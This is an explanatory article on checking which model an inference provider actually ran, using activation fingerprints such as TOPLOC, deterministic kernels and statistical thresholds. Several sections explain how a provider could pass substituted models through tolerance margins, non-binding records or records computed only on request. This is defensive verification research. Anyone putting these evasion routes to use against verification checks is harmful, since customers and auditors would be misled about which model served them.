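# Activation fingerprints and locality-sensitive hashing for cheap verification of language model inference

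## Why hashing a second run does not verify a model's output

Activation fingerprints are short records of the numbers that a language model computes internally while it produces text. They let someone check afterwards which model produced the text. Customers need this check because few of them run large models themselves. Most send prompts to a company and pay it to run the model on its own graphics processors (GPUs). When a developer has published a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it, any company with enough GPUs can sell access under the same model name.

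Such a company is the provider. The verifier is any customer, auditor or other machine in a network that checks the provider's work and has a copy of the promised weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known fingerprinting scheme, lists changes a provider might make without telling the customer. The provider can store the model's numbers in fewer bits, compress the model's working memory, prune or merge weights, or put a hidden instruction before the customer's prompt. Most of these changes save money. "Substitution" here means any undisclosed change to the promised weights, prompt, precision or sampling.

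The customer sees only text, and a slightly degraded model still writes fluent text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts two cases. Some vendors of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics about how the model called tools. At Anthropic, a bug that stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks, even though it put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Neither case is evidence of fraud, but a provider that wanted to cheat would have had ample opportunity.

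Running the promised model again on the same prompt and checking whether the results match does not verify a language model's output, because honest providers fail this check. The check works for most software, and a cryptographic hash (a function that turns any data into a short digest) lets two parties compare results by exchanging only digests.

### What happens in one run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, which each layer of the model updates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses the scores to choose the next token. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the rule chooses the token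 with the highest score, so sampling adds no randomness.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes existing text, such as the prompt, in one parallel pass. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. Each layer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, which requires a key vector and a value vector for each of them. The inference engine (the software that runs the model) stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text, which gives providers a reason to compress it.

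Decode is slow because the GPU spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill often reaches 3 to 5 times the throughput of decode. Because the answer already exists, the verifier can run the prompt and answer through the model together in a single prefill pass, called the replay, and recover the hidden states at every position.

GPUs commonly hold these numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. For a sign *s*, an exponent field *e* and a mantissa field *m*, an ordinary value is

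(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*/128).

In bf16, the exponent sets the scale, and the mantissa picks one of 128 evenly spaced values within it. Between 256 and 512 these values are 2 apart, so bf16 cannot represent 257. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) compares bf16 with other common formats. fp32 has the same 8 exponent bits but 23 mantissa bits, while the variant of the 8-bit format fp8 studied in the paper has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

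### Why honest runs disagree

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Take 256, 1 and 1 in bf16. Going left to right, 256 + 1 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the total is 256. Add the two 1s first and the total is 258. (GPUs usually keep running totals in fp32 and round to bf16 only when they write a result to memory, so a typical error is much smaller than this. But a model performs billions of additions per token, and each layer works on the rounded output of the last.)

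The resulting noise comes mainly from changes in the batch, the set of customers' requests that the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He from September 2025, shows that a common explanation, that the GPU's parallel threads finish in a random order, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU, gives the same bits every time.

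Suppose a GPU has to add up 1,000 products for one request. If the batch is large, each core can compute the whole sum for its own request. If the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the engine may split the sum into four groups of 250 and add the subtotals at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which may change the last bits of the result. The customer can't control how busy the server is, and from the outside the result looks random.

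The post's experiment sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Two tokens had nearly equal scores, so the noise determined which one the model picked, and each choice led to a different continuation.

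This noise can change answers as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through a smaller Qwen3 model on SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, and varied only the load on the server. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33.

Batch size is only one of the things that reorder a sum:

- **The GPU model.** The circuits that multiply matrices have a summation order fixed in silicon, and it differs between generations. Badash and colleagues give a four-term product whose exact value is about 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0.
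- **The kernel**, meaning the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured hidden states 1–5% apart on the same type of GPU after a major update to NVIDIA's software libraries.
- **Tensor parallelism**, which spreads each matrix over several GPUs. Every GPU computes a partial sum and the GPUs then add the parts, so four GPUs group the terms differently from eight.
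- **The split between prefill and decode.** If a request prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50, as Xin and colleagues point out, attention groups its terms differently than if it had prefilled all 150.

The split between prefill and decode affects every scheme in this field, because the provider decodes and the verifier prefills. Even with identical GPUs and software, the two add numbers in different orders. The resulting numerical errors also build up along the text, since later tokens are computed from a KV cache that already contains earlier errors, though Ong and colleagues found the growth moderate over about 2,000 tokens.

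### What a cryptographic hash does with this noise

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is designed so that changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest. Comparing two digests therefore shows whether the inputs are identical, but not how close they are.

When a model repeats a computation, its activations are close to the originals but almost never identical. Ong and colleagues compared the last hidden state that Llama 3.1 8B computed at the 2,048th generated token during decode with the one it computed during replay, over 2,000 queries. About 8.5% of the 8,192,000 exponent fields differed, or some 350 in an average vector of 4,096 entries. This count excludes mismatches in the mantissas, which are more fragile. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the whole vector would have rejected essentially all of these runs, even though they were honest. Ong and colleagues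 raise this objection against VeriSplit, an earlier proposal that applied a cryptographic hash to activations.

Rounding the activations to a coarser grid before hashing does not reliably make honest runs match, because noise can push values near the edge of a grid cell into the next cell. If noise moves each entry by 0.01% of a cell's width, each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing an edge. Over 4,096 entries, treated as independent, about a third of honest runs would still produce the wrong digest. Wider cells would lower that share, but they would also erase the traces that a substitution leaves. One proposal for verifying training uses rounding and has the trainer store its rounding decisions, which Badash and colleagues criticise for the storage it takes.

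Locality-sensitive hashing instead makes similar inputs likely to get the same hash. A family of hash functions is locality-sensitive if, for a function *h* drawn at random from it, the probability that *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*) is at least *p*₁ whenever *x* and *y* are within some distance *r* of each other, and at most a smaller *p*₂ whenever they are further apart than some larger distance. One textbook method is to draw a random plane through the origin and record, as one bit, which side of it a vector falls on. Two vectors at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180°, which is 99% at 1.8° and 50% at a right angle. Work on inference verification uses the term a little more loosely, requiring only that similar hidden states give similar records. The verifier then measures how far apart two records are.

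Verification with a locality-sensitive hash requires someone to decide how large a difference to accept. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest is practically impossible, but a locality-sensitive hash produces near-matches by design, so a substitution will pass if it changes the hidden states no more than a change of GPU would. Badash and colleagues raise this objection to TOPLOC, arguing that nobody has shown that accepting small discrepancies is safe against a provider who tries to exploit them.

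Cryptographic hashes do keep one job in these schemes. A commitment is a value that a party publishes in advance and that fixes some data, so that the party can reveal the data later but cannot change it. The digest of a provider's own saved numbers works well as a commitment, since the provider will be revealing those same numbers and not a recomputed version of them. The noise matters only when the verifier compares the revealed numbers with its own, and that comparison can allow a tolerance. (Some schemes commit to many activations at once through a tree of hashes.)

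### Removing the noise instead

If the noise comes from the order of addition, an engine could remove it by fixing the order. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output whatever other requests share its batch and wherever it sits among them. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this for attention by fixing the size of each split and letting the number of splits vary. A cache of 1,000 entries then always breaks into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. This makes verification very simple, because the verifier can rerun the model and test for exact equality, without setting a tolerance that a cheat could exploit.

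Early deterministic kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short completions in 26 seconds with standard vLLM and in 42 seconds with its own deterministic kernels. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source engines, both added a deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reported that a single request for determinism forced its whole batch through the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56%, and suggested that this may be why the technique had largely been limited to debugging and verification.

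That has changed during 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used batch-invariant kernels throughout a frontier model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calls the overhead in decoding "negligible", though its account of the kernels gives no figure. Other systems leave the kernels mostly unchanged and control what reaches them. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and adds 5.4–6.9% to vLLM's latency, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it. Xin and colleagues fix only the few batch-dependent values that the engine reads when it selects a kernel. Their system's latency per token is 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' built-in modes, though the highest of those figures come from servers whose queues were overflowing. Their system's settings also have to suit the traffic, and one test took over four times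 as long with settings tuned for the wrong kind of workload.

In their most relevant test for verification, they sampled 512 outputs from each of three models of up to 70 billion parameters, using a fixed random seed. They reproduced every output bit for bit, both when they generated it again in different batches and when they rescored the finished text. So a provider willing to change its engine can now have exact verification with a modest loss of speed.

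Mixed hardware is a much bigger obstacle. Xin and colleagues get matching outputs only when the engine build, GPU type, number of GPUs and settings are all the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the dependence on the number of GPUs by making every configuration add numbers in the same fixed tree order. No similar method is available for the GPU type, because the hardware itself fixes part of the order. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, which means that each chip can reproduce its own outputs under different loads, but an AMD chip's outputs may still differ from an NVIDIA chip's. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real deployments mix engines, custom kernels and GPU types.

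Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly disagrees, arguing that a verifier can reproduce an honest run exactly on entirely different hardware if it has enough information about the original run. His emulator runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. In the attention part of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it matched the real GPU on all 71 million intermediate values he compared. With exact reproduction, a plain cryptographic hash of the last hidden state would be enough to verify the run. Badash and colleagues also achieve exact reproduction, but only for matrix multiplication.

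For the emulation to work, the provider has to disclose its GPU type, its software versions and any custom kernels, how it divides the model over GPUs, and the batch size at every step. The emulator so far covers only NVIDIA chips and models without expert routing. Most frontier models use expert routing, in which each token uses only part of the network. Emulation may well be the better method between two parties who have agreed on a known stack. A verifier who has to accept any hardware, from providers who log very little, still needs a comparison that tolerates small numerical differences.

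### Record, replay, compare

Fingerprinting schemes accept the noise and work around it, and they all have the same three parts.

While the provider generates the answer, it saves a fingerprint derived from its hidden states or output probabilities, and hands it over or commits to it. The fingerprint has to be short because the raw states are large. Ong and colleagues calculate that the raw last-layer states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B would fill 6.7 terabytes.

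The verifier *replays* the inference by running one prefill pass over the prompt and the claimed answer with the promised weights. This is a full run of the model, though faster than generating the answer. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the verifier skip that run, but Karvonen and colleagues call the provider's computational overhead prohibitive for language models.

The verifier then compares the two sets of numbers, reduces the difference to a score (or a few), and rejects the run if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that the threshold wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold catches more substitutions but also accuses more honest providers. At a false positive rate of 1%, a marketplace that checks a million honest answers a day makes 10,000 false accusations.

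Researchers often summarise a score's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of cheats caught against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest run scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC covers every threshold, a score can have a high AUC and still miss many substitutions at the very low false positive rates a marketplace would need.

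## How TOPLOC turns activations into a short record

TOPLOC's fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output. Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models on computers owned by many parties, released the scheme in January 2025. Ong and colleagues published it that July in the proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They call the fingerprint a "proof", although a verifier must compare it with a replay before it proves anything.

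The provider makes the record while it generates the answer:

1. Collect the last layer's hidden states for a group of 32 tokens.
2. Keep the 128 entries that are largest in absolute value, and note the position (the index) of each.
3. Find a modulus under which the 128 indices stay distinct.
4. Fit a polynomial through the 128 pairs of index and value.
5. Store the modulus and the polynomial's coefficients, and discard everything else.

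The last hidden state is convenient to record because the engine already computes it to choose the next token. A change to the weights anywhere in the model can also affect it.

TOPLOC numbers the entries as if the 32 hidden states were laid end to end. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so the full row has 131,072, indexed from 0 to 131,071.

### Why the largest entries

An honest replay reproduces large entries much better than small ones. The earlier figure of 8.5% for changed exponent fields covered all 4,096 entries of the hidden state. Over the same 2,000 queries, Ong and colleagues found few changed exponents among the 128 largest entries, so nearly all of the mismatches came from smaller ones.

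Cancellation explains the difference. Each entry of a hidden state is a sum of many positive and negative terms, and it ends up near zero when these terms almost cancel. The rounding errors come from the individual terms, so they don't shrink with the total. Suppose the noise in every entry is about 0.01. An entry of 20 might then come out as 20.01. Neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart in that range, so the stored number usually won't change. An entry of 0.01 might come out as 0.02, or as 0.0001, or with the opposite sign. Its exponent field, which gives the power of two at or just below the number's size, could take almost any small value. The exponent of a large entry changes only if the entry is very close to a power of two.

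Increasing *k*, the number of entries to keep, gives the verifier more numbers to compare, but the additional numbers are smaller and noisier.

Noise can also change which entries are selected. The 128th and 129th largest entries are often nearly equal, and the verifier's replay may rank them in the opposite order even when the provider is honest. The verifier's list of indices then differs slightly from the provider's, so the comparison has to allow for a few mismatches.

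### Fitting the polynomial

TOPLOC stores 128 entries as a polynomial because this takes about a third of the space needed to list their indices and values.

Exactly one straight line passes through two points with different *x*-coordinates. More generally, exactly one polynomial of degree at most *n* − 1 passes through *n* such points. If *x* is an entry's index and *y* is its value, 128 entries determine a polynomial of degree at most 127, which has 128 coefficients. Evaluating the polynomial at any of the 128 indices returns that entry's value.

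TOPLOC does this in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus, so every coefficient is a whole number smaller than the modulus. In ordinary arithmetic the numbers would be impractically large, since 100,000 to the power of 127 has 636 digits.

The values have to be whole numbers too. A bf16 number occupies 16 bits, and TOPLOC treats those bits as an integer. With the sign *s*, exponent field *e* and mantissa field *m* from before, the integer is

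32,768 × *s* + 128 × *e* + *m*.

For example, 2.5 has *s* = 0, *e* = 128 and *m* = 32, which gives 16,416. The next larger bf16 number, 2.515625, gives 16,417. Neighbouring bf16 numbers of the same sign thus become neighbouring integers, which will matter when the verifier measures how far apart two values are.

For example, let the modulus be 31 and *k* be 3, and suppose the three largest entries are at indices 1, 4 and 6, with values 10, 25 and 7. The provider can build the polynomial one point at a time.

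- The constant 10 fits the point (1, 10).
- The slope from there to (4, 25) is 15/3 = 5, so 10 + 5(*x* − 1) fits both points.
- At *x* = 6 this line gives 35, which is 4 modulo 31. The value should be 7, so it is 3 too low. Adding *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 4) leaves the other two points alone and adds 10*c* at *x* = 6. The provider needs 10*c* to equal 3 modulo 31, and *c* = 22 works, because 220 = 7 × 31 + 3.

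Multiplying out gives 22*x*² − 105*x* + 93, and reducing the coefficients modulo 31 leaves

P(*x*) = 22*x*² + 19*x*.

The record consists of the modulus 31 and the coefficients 0, 19 and 22. It doesn't list the indices 1, 4 and 6. A verifier who replays the text with the same model will find the largest entries at those indices, and can evaluate P there to recover 10, 25 and 7. For example, P(6) = 906 = 29 × 31 + 7, which leaves a remainder of 7.

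Suppose the provider ran a different model, and the verifier's third index is 2 instead of 6. P(2) is 126, which is 2 modulo 31. This result is unrelated to the 7 that the provider stored and to whatever activation the verifier computed at index 2. The verifier can therefore detect a wrong index from the wrong value it produces, without a separate list of indices.

In a full-size record, a wrong index will occasionally produce a plausible value by chance. Of the roughly 65,500 possible results, 256 have any given exponent (128 mantissas with either sign), so the value from a wrong index has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching the exponent that the verifier computed. When several dozen indices are wrong, these chance matches hardly help someone who is cheating.

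### Which modulus

TOPLOC needs a modulus because two bytes can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and indices can be larger. A group of 32 tokens has indices up to 131,071, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has over 4 million entries. TOPLOC therefore replaces each index with its remainder modulo *m*. Two indices that differ by a multiple of *m* then become the same *x*, and if the values at those indices differ, no polynomial can pass through both points. The provider therefore has to search for a modulus that gives all 128 indices different remainders.

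Ong and colleagues' pseudocode for this search starts at 65,536 and works downwards. If the indices were scattered at random over a long text, the first attempt would succeed about 88% of the time. The 128 indices form 8,128 pairs, and each pair collides with a probability of about 1 in 65,536, which gives an average of 0.124 collisions.

(Real indices are probably less scattered. With 4,096 entries per token, 65,536 is exactly 16 tokens, so an entry collides with the entry at the same place in the vector 16 tokens later. Language models often have a few places in the vector that are large at almost every token, and for such a model 65,536 would fail more often than the random estimate suggests.)

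However, 65,536 cannot be the modulus for fitting the polynomial, because fitting requires dividing by the differences between indices, and even numbers have no inverse modulo 65,536. Any set of 128 indices contains many pairs with an even difference. The toy example could solve 10*c* = 3 modulo 31 because 31 is prime, and every number except 0 has an inverse modulo a prime. Modulo an even number, the same equation has no solution, since 10*c* is always even and can never equal 3.

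The problem also shows up in the last bit. Modulo 65,536, a polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives results of the same parity at all even values of *x*. The interpolation could therefore work only if the last mantissa bits of all the activations at even indices matched, and in real activations they don't. A smaller problem is that 65,536 is one too large for a two-byte field. The pseudocode is therefore incomplete, and a working implementation must use a different modulus for the interpolation.

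The sample output of the library that Ong and colleagues released shows that it uses the prime 65,497. All five sample records begin with this number, written as the hexadecimal bytes ff d9, and the rest of each record makes sense if the polynomial arithmetic uses it too.

The samples are small enough to check by hand. Each token has a hidden state of 16 random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the library groups the generated tokens in threes, and *k* is 4. After the modulus, the record for the first three generated tokens contains the coefficients 52,152, 39,665, 34,341 and 21,664, from the lowest power to the highest. There are 48 possible indices. At most of them the polynomial gives absurd activations when evaluated modulo 65,497, such as −24 million at index 0, 168 at index 3 and 0.00000000002 at index 7. Exactly four indices give numbers that could be the largest of 48 draws from a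 bell curve:

| Index | P(index) modulo 65,497 | As a bf16 number | Generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49,176 | −2.375 | 1st |
| 6 | 49,124 | −1.781 | 1st |
| 35 | 49,187 | −2.547 | 3rd |
| 44 | 16,418 | 2.531 | 3rd |

The library's sample verification supports this reading. It multiplies all the activations by 1.01 and reports a mean mantissa error of 2 for this group. Multiplying each of the four numbers in the table by 1.01 and rounding to bf16 also raises its mantissa field by 2.

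Reduction modulo 65,497 doesn't change any finite activation, so it loses no accuracy. In bf16, the integers from 65,408 upwards represent minus infinity and "not a number" codes, and every finite activation has a smaller integer.

The samples don't show what the library does when two indices collide modulo 65,497, since none of them has more than 80 entries. After a collision, the provider needs another modulus for the indices, and the next one down, 65,496, is even. If the library also did its polynomial arithmetic modulo 65,496, the division problem would come back. The natural solution is to shorten the indices with any smaller modulus that keeps them distinct, but always do the arithmetic modulo the prime 65,497. The shortened indices would all be below the prime, so the interpolation would always work.

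### How the tokens share a record

The table also shows that in step 2 the library picks the 128 largest entries from the hidden states of all 32 tokens together, not from a single token's hidden state. In the sample, two of the four entries come from the first token, two from the third, and none from the second.

A token with moderate activations may therefore have no entry in the record. The check can still detect a change at that token indirectly, because later tokens' activations depend on its keys and values in the KV cache.

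The prompt is covered even more sparsely than the generated tokens. The library makes a single record for the entire prompt, regardless of length, and the user can switch that record off. In the sample, the prompt has five tokens, and the four stored entries come from its last three. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, the same 128 entries would have to represent over 4 million. A different prompt would also change the hidden states of the generated tokens, which have their own records, so the sparse coverage of the prompt matters less than it may seem.

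The library starts a new record after each full group, and any tokens left over at the end get a full-size record of their own. For example, ten generated tokens in groups of three produce four decode records, and the last covers a single token.

### The size of the record

With *k* = 128, the record takes 258 bytes, with 2 for the modulus and 2 for each of the 128 coefficients. Storing the hidden states directly for the same 32 tokens would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes (the 262 KB that Ong and colleagues use for comparison), which is 1,016 times as much.

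Each record stores 128 entries, one thirty-second of what a single token produces, and covers 32 tokens. This makes it about 32 × 32 = 1,024 times smaller than the full activations. The exact saving is slightly less because the record also includes two bytes for the modulus.

This calculation leaves out the indices because the polynomial doesn't store them. The verifier gets them from its own replay. If the provider stored a list instead, with a four-byte integer for each index and two bytes for each value, every entry would take six bytes rather than two. The record would grow to 768 bytes, and the reduction would fall from about 1,000-fold to about 340-fold. Packing each index into 17 bits, which is enough for indices below 131,072, would shrink the list to 528 bytes, still about twice the size of the polynomial.

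A 500-token answer needs 16 records, plus one for the prompt, for a total of about 4.4 KB. That is roughly twice the size of the answer's text, assuming about four characters per token. The library can also write records in base64, which represents bytes as ordinary characters, at 344 characters per record.

The size of a record doesn't depend on the width of the model. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 entries per token, twice as many as the 8B model, but its records also take 258 bytes with the same *k* and group size, so the saving doubles. The 100,000 queries whose raw states would fill 6.7 terabytes would need about 3.3 gigabytes of records, even if the model generated all 4,096 tokens of every query. A provider could store these records for months at little expense in case someone asks for a check.

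### In what sense the record is a hash

Similar hidden states do not produce similar coefficients. If noise raises the third value in the toy example from 7 to 8, the polynomial's coefficients change from 22, 19 and 0 to 19, 3 and 19. Comparing two TOPLOC records coefficient by coefficient would therefore show little more than whether they match, as with two SHA-256 digests.

The similarity reappears when the verifier evaluates the polynomial. At indices 1, 4 and 6, the new polynomial gives 10, 25 and 8, where the old one gave 10, 25 and 7. TOPLOC is locality-sensitive in the sense that a verifier who has a record and a nearby hidden state can measure how close they are. However, the verifier has to compare the record with activations, not with another record.

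TOPLOC is locality-sensitive hashing only in the looser sense of the term. The textbook definition requires that two honest runs usually produce the same record, but TOPLOC's records are the same only if all 128 indices and all 128 values match to the last bit, barring rare coincidences.

TOPLOC's record is also not a cryptographic commitment, because by itself it is neither *binding* nor *hiding*. A commitment must be binding, meaning that the author can't change the data, and should usually be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the data before the author reveals it.

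The record doesn't keep the activations secret, because anyone can evaluate its polynomial. In the library's sample, this was enough to recover four activations. The stored entries are harder to identify in a full-size record. If they shared three exponents, for example, about 1,500 of the other indices would give plausible values by chance. Anyone with the text and the weights can also recompute the activations. The verifier needs both, so the lack of secrecy does little harm in TOPLOC's intended setting.

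The record is also not binding. The polynomial 22*x*² + 19*x* also passes through (2, 2), (3, 7) and (5, 25) modulo 31, so a provider with those three entries would have produced the same record as one with 10, 25 and 7 at indices 1, 4 and 6. Unlike with SHA-256, anyone can find such a second input, by reading other points off the curve. The record also constrains the remaining 130,944 entries of the group only to be smaller than the ones it keeps.

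The record doesn't show when the provider made it, either. A provider that has to produce records only on request could run a cheaper model for every customer, wait until the verifier picks an answer to check, and then use the promised model to compute only that answer's record. The provider therefore has to send each record, or at least its digest, with the answer.

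## How the verifier recomputes, compares and sets its thresholds

The verifier in TOPLOC starts with the prompt, the answer, the provider's records and its own copy of the weights. It then does the following:

1. Run the prompt and answer through the model in one prefill pass, and collect the last layer's hidden states.
2. Divide them into the same groups that the provider used, and find the 128 largest entries of each group.
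3. Reduce each entry's index by the modulus in the record and evaluate the record's polynomial there. If the provider also had this entry among its 128 largest, the result is the provider's value for it.
4. Count the entries for which the two values have different exponent fields.
5. For the other entries, take the absolute difference between the two mantissa fields, and compute the mean and median of these differences.
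6. Reject the record if any of the three numbers exceeds its threshold.

For bf16, Ong and colleagues set the thresholds at 38 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median of 8. For fp32, the corresponding thresholds are 8, 256 and 128.

Here is the comparison for a record with only five entries:

| Provider's value | Verifier's value | Exponent fields | Mantissa fields | Result |
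|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.515625 | 128, 128 | 32, 33 | difference of 1 |
| −1.75 | −1.75 | 127, 127 | 96, 96 | difference of 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.234375 | 127, 127 | 32, 30 | difference of 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.99609375 | 127, 126 | 0, 127 | mismatch |
| 0.00000000002 | 0.984375 | 91, 126 | not compared | mismatch |

The verifier counts two mismatches, and the other three differences have a mean and median of 1. The entry in the last row was not among the provider's largest, so the polynomial returned an unrelated number for it.

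The fp32 thresholds for the mantissa are larger numbers than the bf16 ones, but they are far stricter because an fp32 step is much smaller. A step in a bf16 mantissa is 1/128 of the power of two at or just below the value, so a mean difference of 10 steps is 4–8% of the value. The fp32 mantissa has 23 bits, so 256 of its steps are at most 0.003% of the value.

The mean and median checks catch different patterns of error. If 12 of 100 matching entries differ by 100 steps and the rest agree, the mean is 12 and the median is 0, so only the mean exceeds its threshold. If all 100 differ by 9 steps, both are 9 and only the median exceeds its threshold.

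Ong and colleagues' software library returns the three numbers for each record but no pass-or-fail result, so every verifier must apply its own thresholds. The library also counts matches, while the thresholds are set in mismatches, so the limit of 38 mismatches corresponds to 90 matches. In the library's sample run, every exponent still matches after the 1% change to the activations.

### Why honest runs produce mismatches

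In the fourth row of the table, 1.0 and 0.99609375 are adjacent bf16 values, but they have different exponents because a new exponent begins at 1.0. The same thing happens at every power of two. An honest provider's entry will therefore produce a mismatch if it is just above such a boundary and the verifier's replay puts it just below.

Comparing the mantissa fields is useless here because they are 0 and 127, the largest possible difference, even though the two numbers are only 0.4% apart. Ong and colleagues therefore compare mantissas only where the exponents match, and they found that the differences are then small.

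TOPLOC could have avoided the boundary problem by subtracting the 16-bit integers that represent the two values, 16,256 and 16,255. But a wrong index returns an arbitrary integer, often tens of thousands away from the right one, and a single error that large would dominate the mean. Counting mismatches limits each entry's contribution to 1.

Boundaries probably explain only a small part of the mismatches. If two honest runs differed by 1% at every entry, and the entries were spread evenly between powers of two on a logarithmic scale, the two values would fall on opposite sides of a power of two in about 1.4% of entries, or fewer than two in 128.

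Differences in which entries rank as largest are likely to matter more. If the 131,072 entries of a group followed a bell curve, the same 1% noise would replace about six of the 128 indices. Rounding to bf16 would also leave about seven entries tied at the cutoff, and different software may break the tie differently.

Mismatches may also come in clusters. If one position in a model's vector is large at almost every token, its values for neighbouring tokens are often similar. If those values all lie near a boundary such as 32, a small shift could push many of them across it at once. A record could then have a high mismatch count even though every number in it is nearly right.

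### How honest runs scored

Ong and colleagues tested this by giving the provider and verifier different setups. They varied the GPU (NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, or its 4090, a consumer graphics card), the number of GPUs sharing the model through tensor parallelism, and the attention kernel, of which they tried three. The worst record from an honest provider had 28 exponent mismatches out of 128, or 22%. The threshold of 38, just under 30%, allows ten more.

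The maximum mismatch count among honest records doesn't by itself show whether a margin of ten is comfortable, because that depends on how quickly high counts become rare. The margin is generous if honest records often have 25 mismatches and never more than 28, but if most have two or three and a single outlier had 28, the next outlier might have 40.

*TAO* (2025), a scheme that settles disputes by tracing them to a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, sets a wider margin than TOPLOC. It measures the error percentiles of each operation over many inputs and several kinds of hardware, then multiplies them all by 3. TOPLOC's threshold is 1.36 times its worst honest case. Neither factor is based on a calculation of how often honest runs would fail. A larger factor makes honest providers less likely to fail the check, but it also lets dishonest ones deviate further without being caught.

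The margin also has to allow for errors that grow along the text, which should cause more mismatches in records near the end of an answer than in those near the start. Ong and colleagues found that this growth was moderate in their tests, so they could use the same thresholds at every position.

Many models now write much longer answers, especially when they reason before replying. If the mismatches keep growing, the later records of a long honest answer will fail before the earlier ones. A verifier who expects such answers should measure honest runs of the same length and might set a looser threshold for later records.

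### What a test with no false positives shows

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected unauthorised changes with 100% accuracy and no false positives in their tests. The absence of false positives was guaranteed, because they chose the thresholds after looking at the error statistics of these same runs, and a threshold above the worst honest score can't reject any of the honest runs used to set it. The result therefore doesn't show how often a new honest record would fail, which is what matters to a provider.

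The data do put an upper bound on that rate. If each honest record fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so after *n* passes and no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on *p* (the "rule of three").

One of the honest tests had 400 prompts with 17 records each, one for the prompt and 16 for the 512 generated tokens. That makes 6,800 records, so the bound is 3/6,800, or 0.044%. A verifier that checks a million honest records could still raise up to about 440 false accusations.

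The bound is still 3/*n* when a single threshold is chosen from the same data and set at the highest honest score. The true failure rate can exceed *p* only if all *n* records missed the worst fraction *p* of the distribution, which again has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. TOPLOC has three thresholds, and if all three are set at the highest honest scores, the bound rises to about 6.3/*n*, or 0.09%.

The upper bound on the false rejection rate is higher for whole answers. If a verifier rejects an answer as soon as one of its 17 records fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 17 × 0.044%, or 0.75%. At that rate, the verifier would wrongly reject 7,500 of every million honest answers.

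The records of one answer aren't independent either, because later tokens depend on the KV cache of earlier ones. In the extreme case, all 17 records would pass or fail together, leaving the test with only 400 independent cases, and 3/400 is again 0.75%.

The real rate could be far lower than these figures, which are not estimates of it, and the margin between 28 and 38 gives some reason to think it is. But a test of this size can't show that the rate is as low as one in a million. Showing that for records would take about 3 million independent passes without a failure.

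The bound also applies only to prompts, models and hardware like those in the test. Ong and colleagues list "unstable prompt mining", where customers search for prompts that make an honest provider more likely to fail, as an open problem. Customers would have a motive to do this if, for example, they got a refund after a failed check. Testing a larger number of ordinary prompts can't rule this out, because the customer would be looking for the cases that a random sample misses.

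A more careful way to choose a threshold is to start from a target false positive rate. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which concerns a checksum for detecting errors in bf16 matrix multiplication, sets the target at less than one in a million multiplications. Each multiplication involves 4,096 separate tests, one per row, so each test may give a false positive only about 2.4 times in 10 billion.

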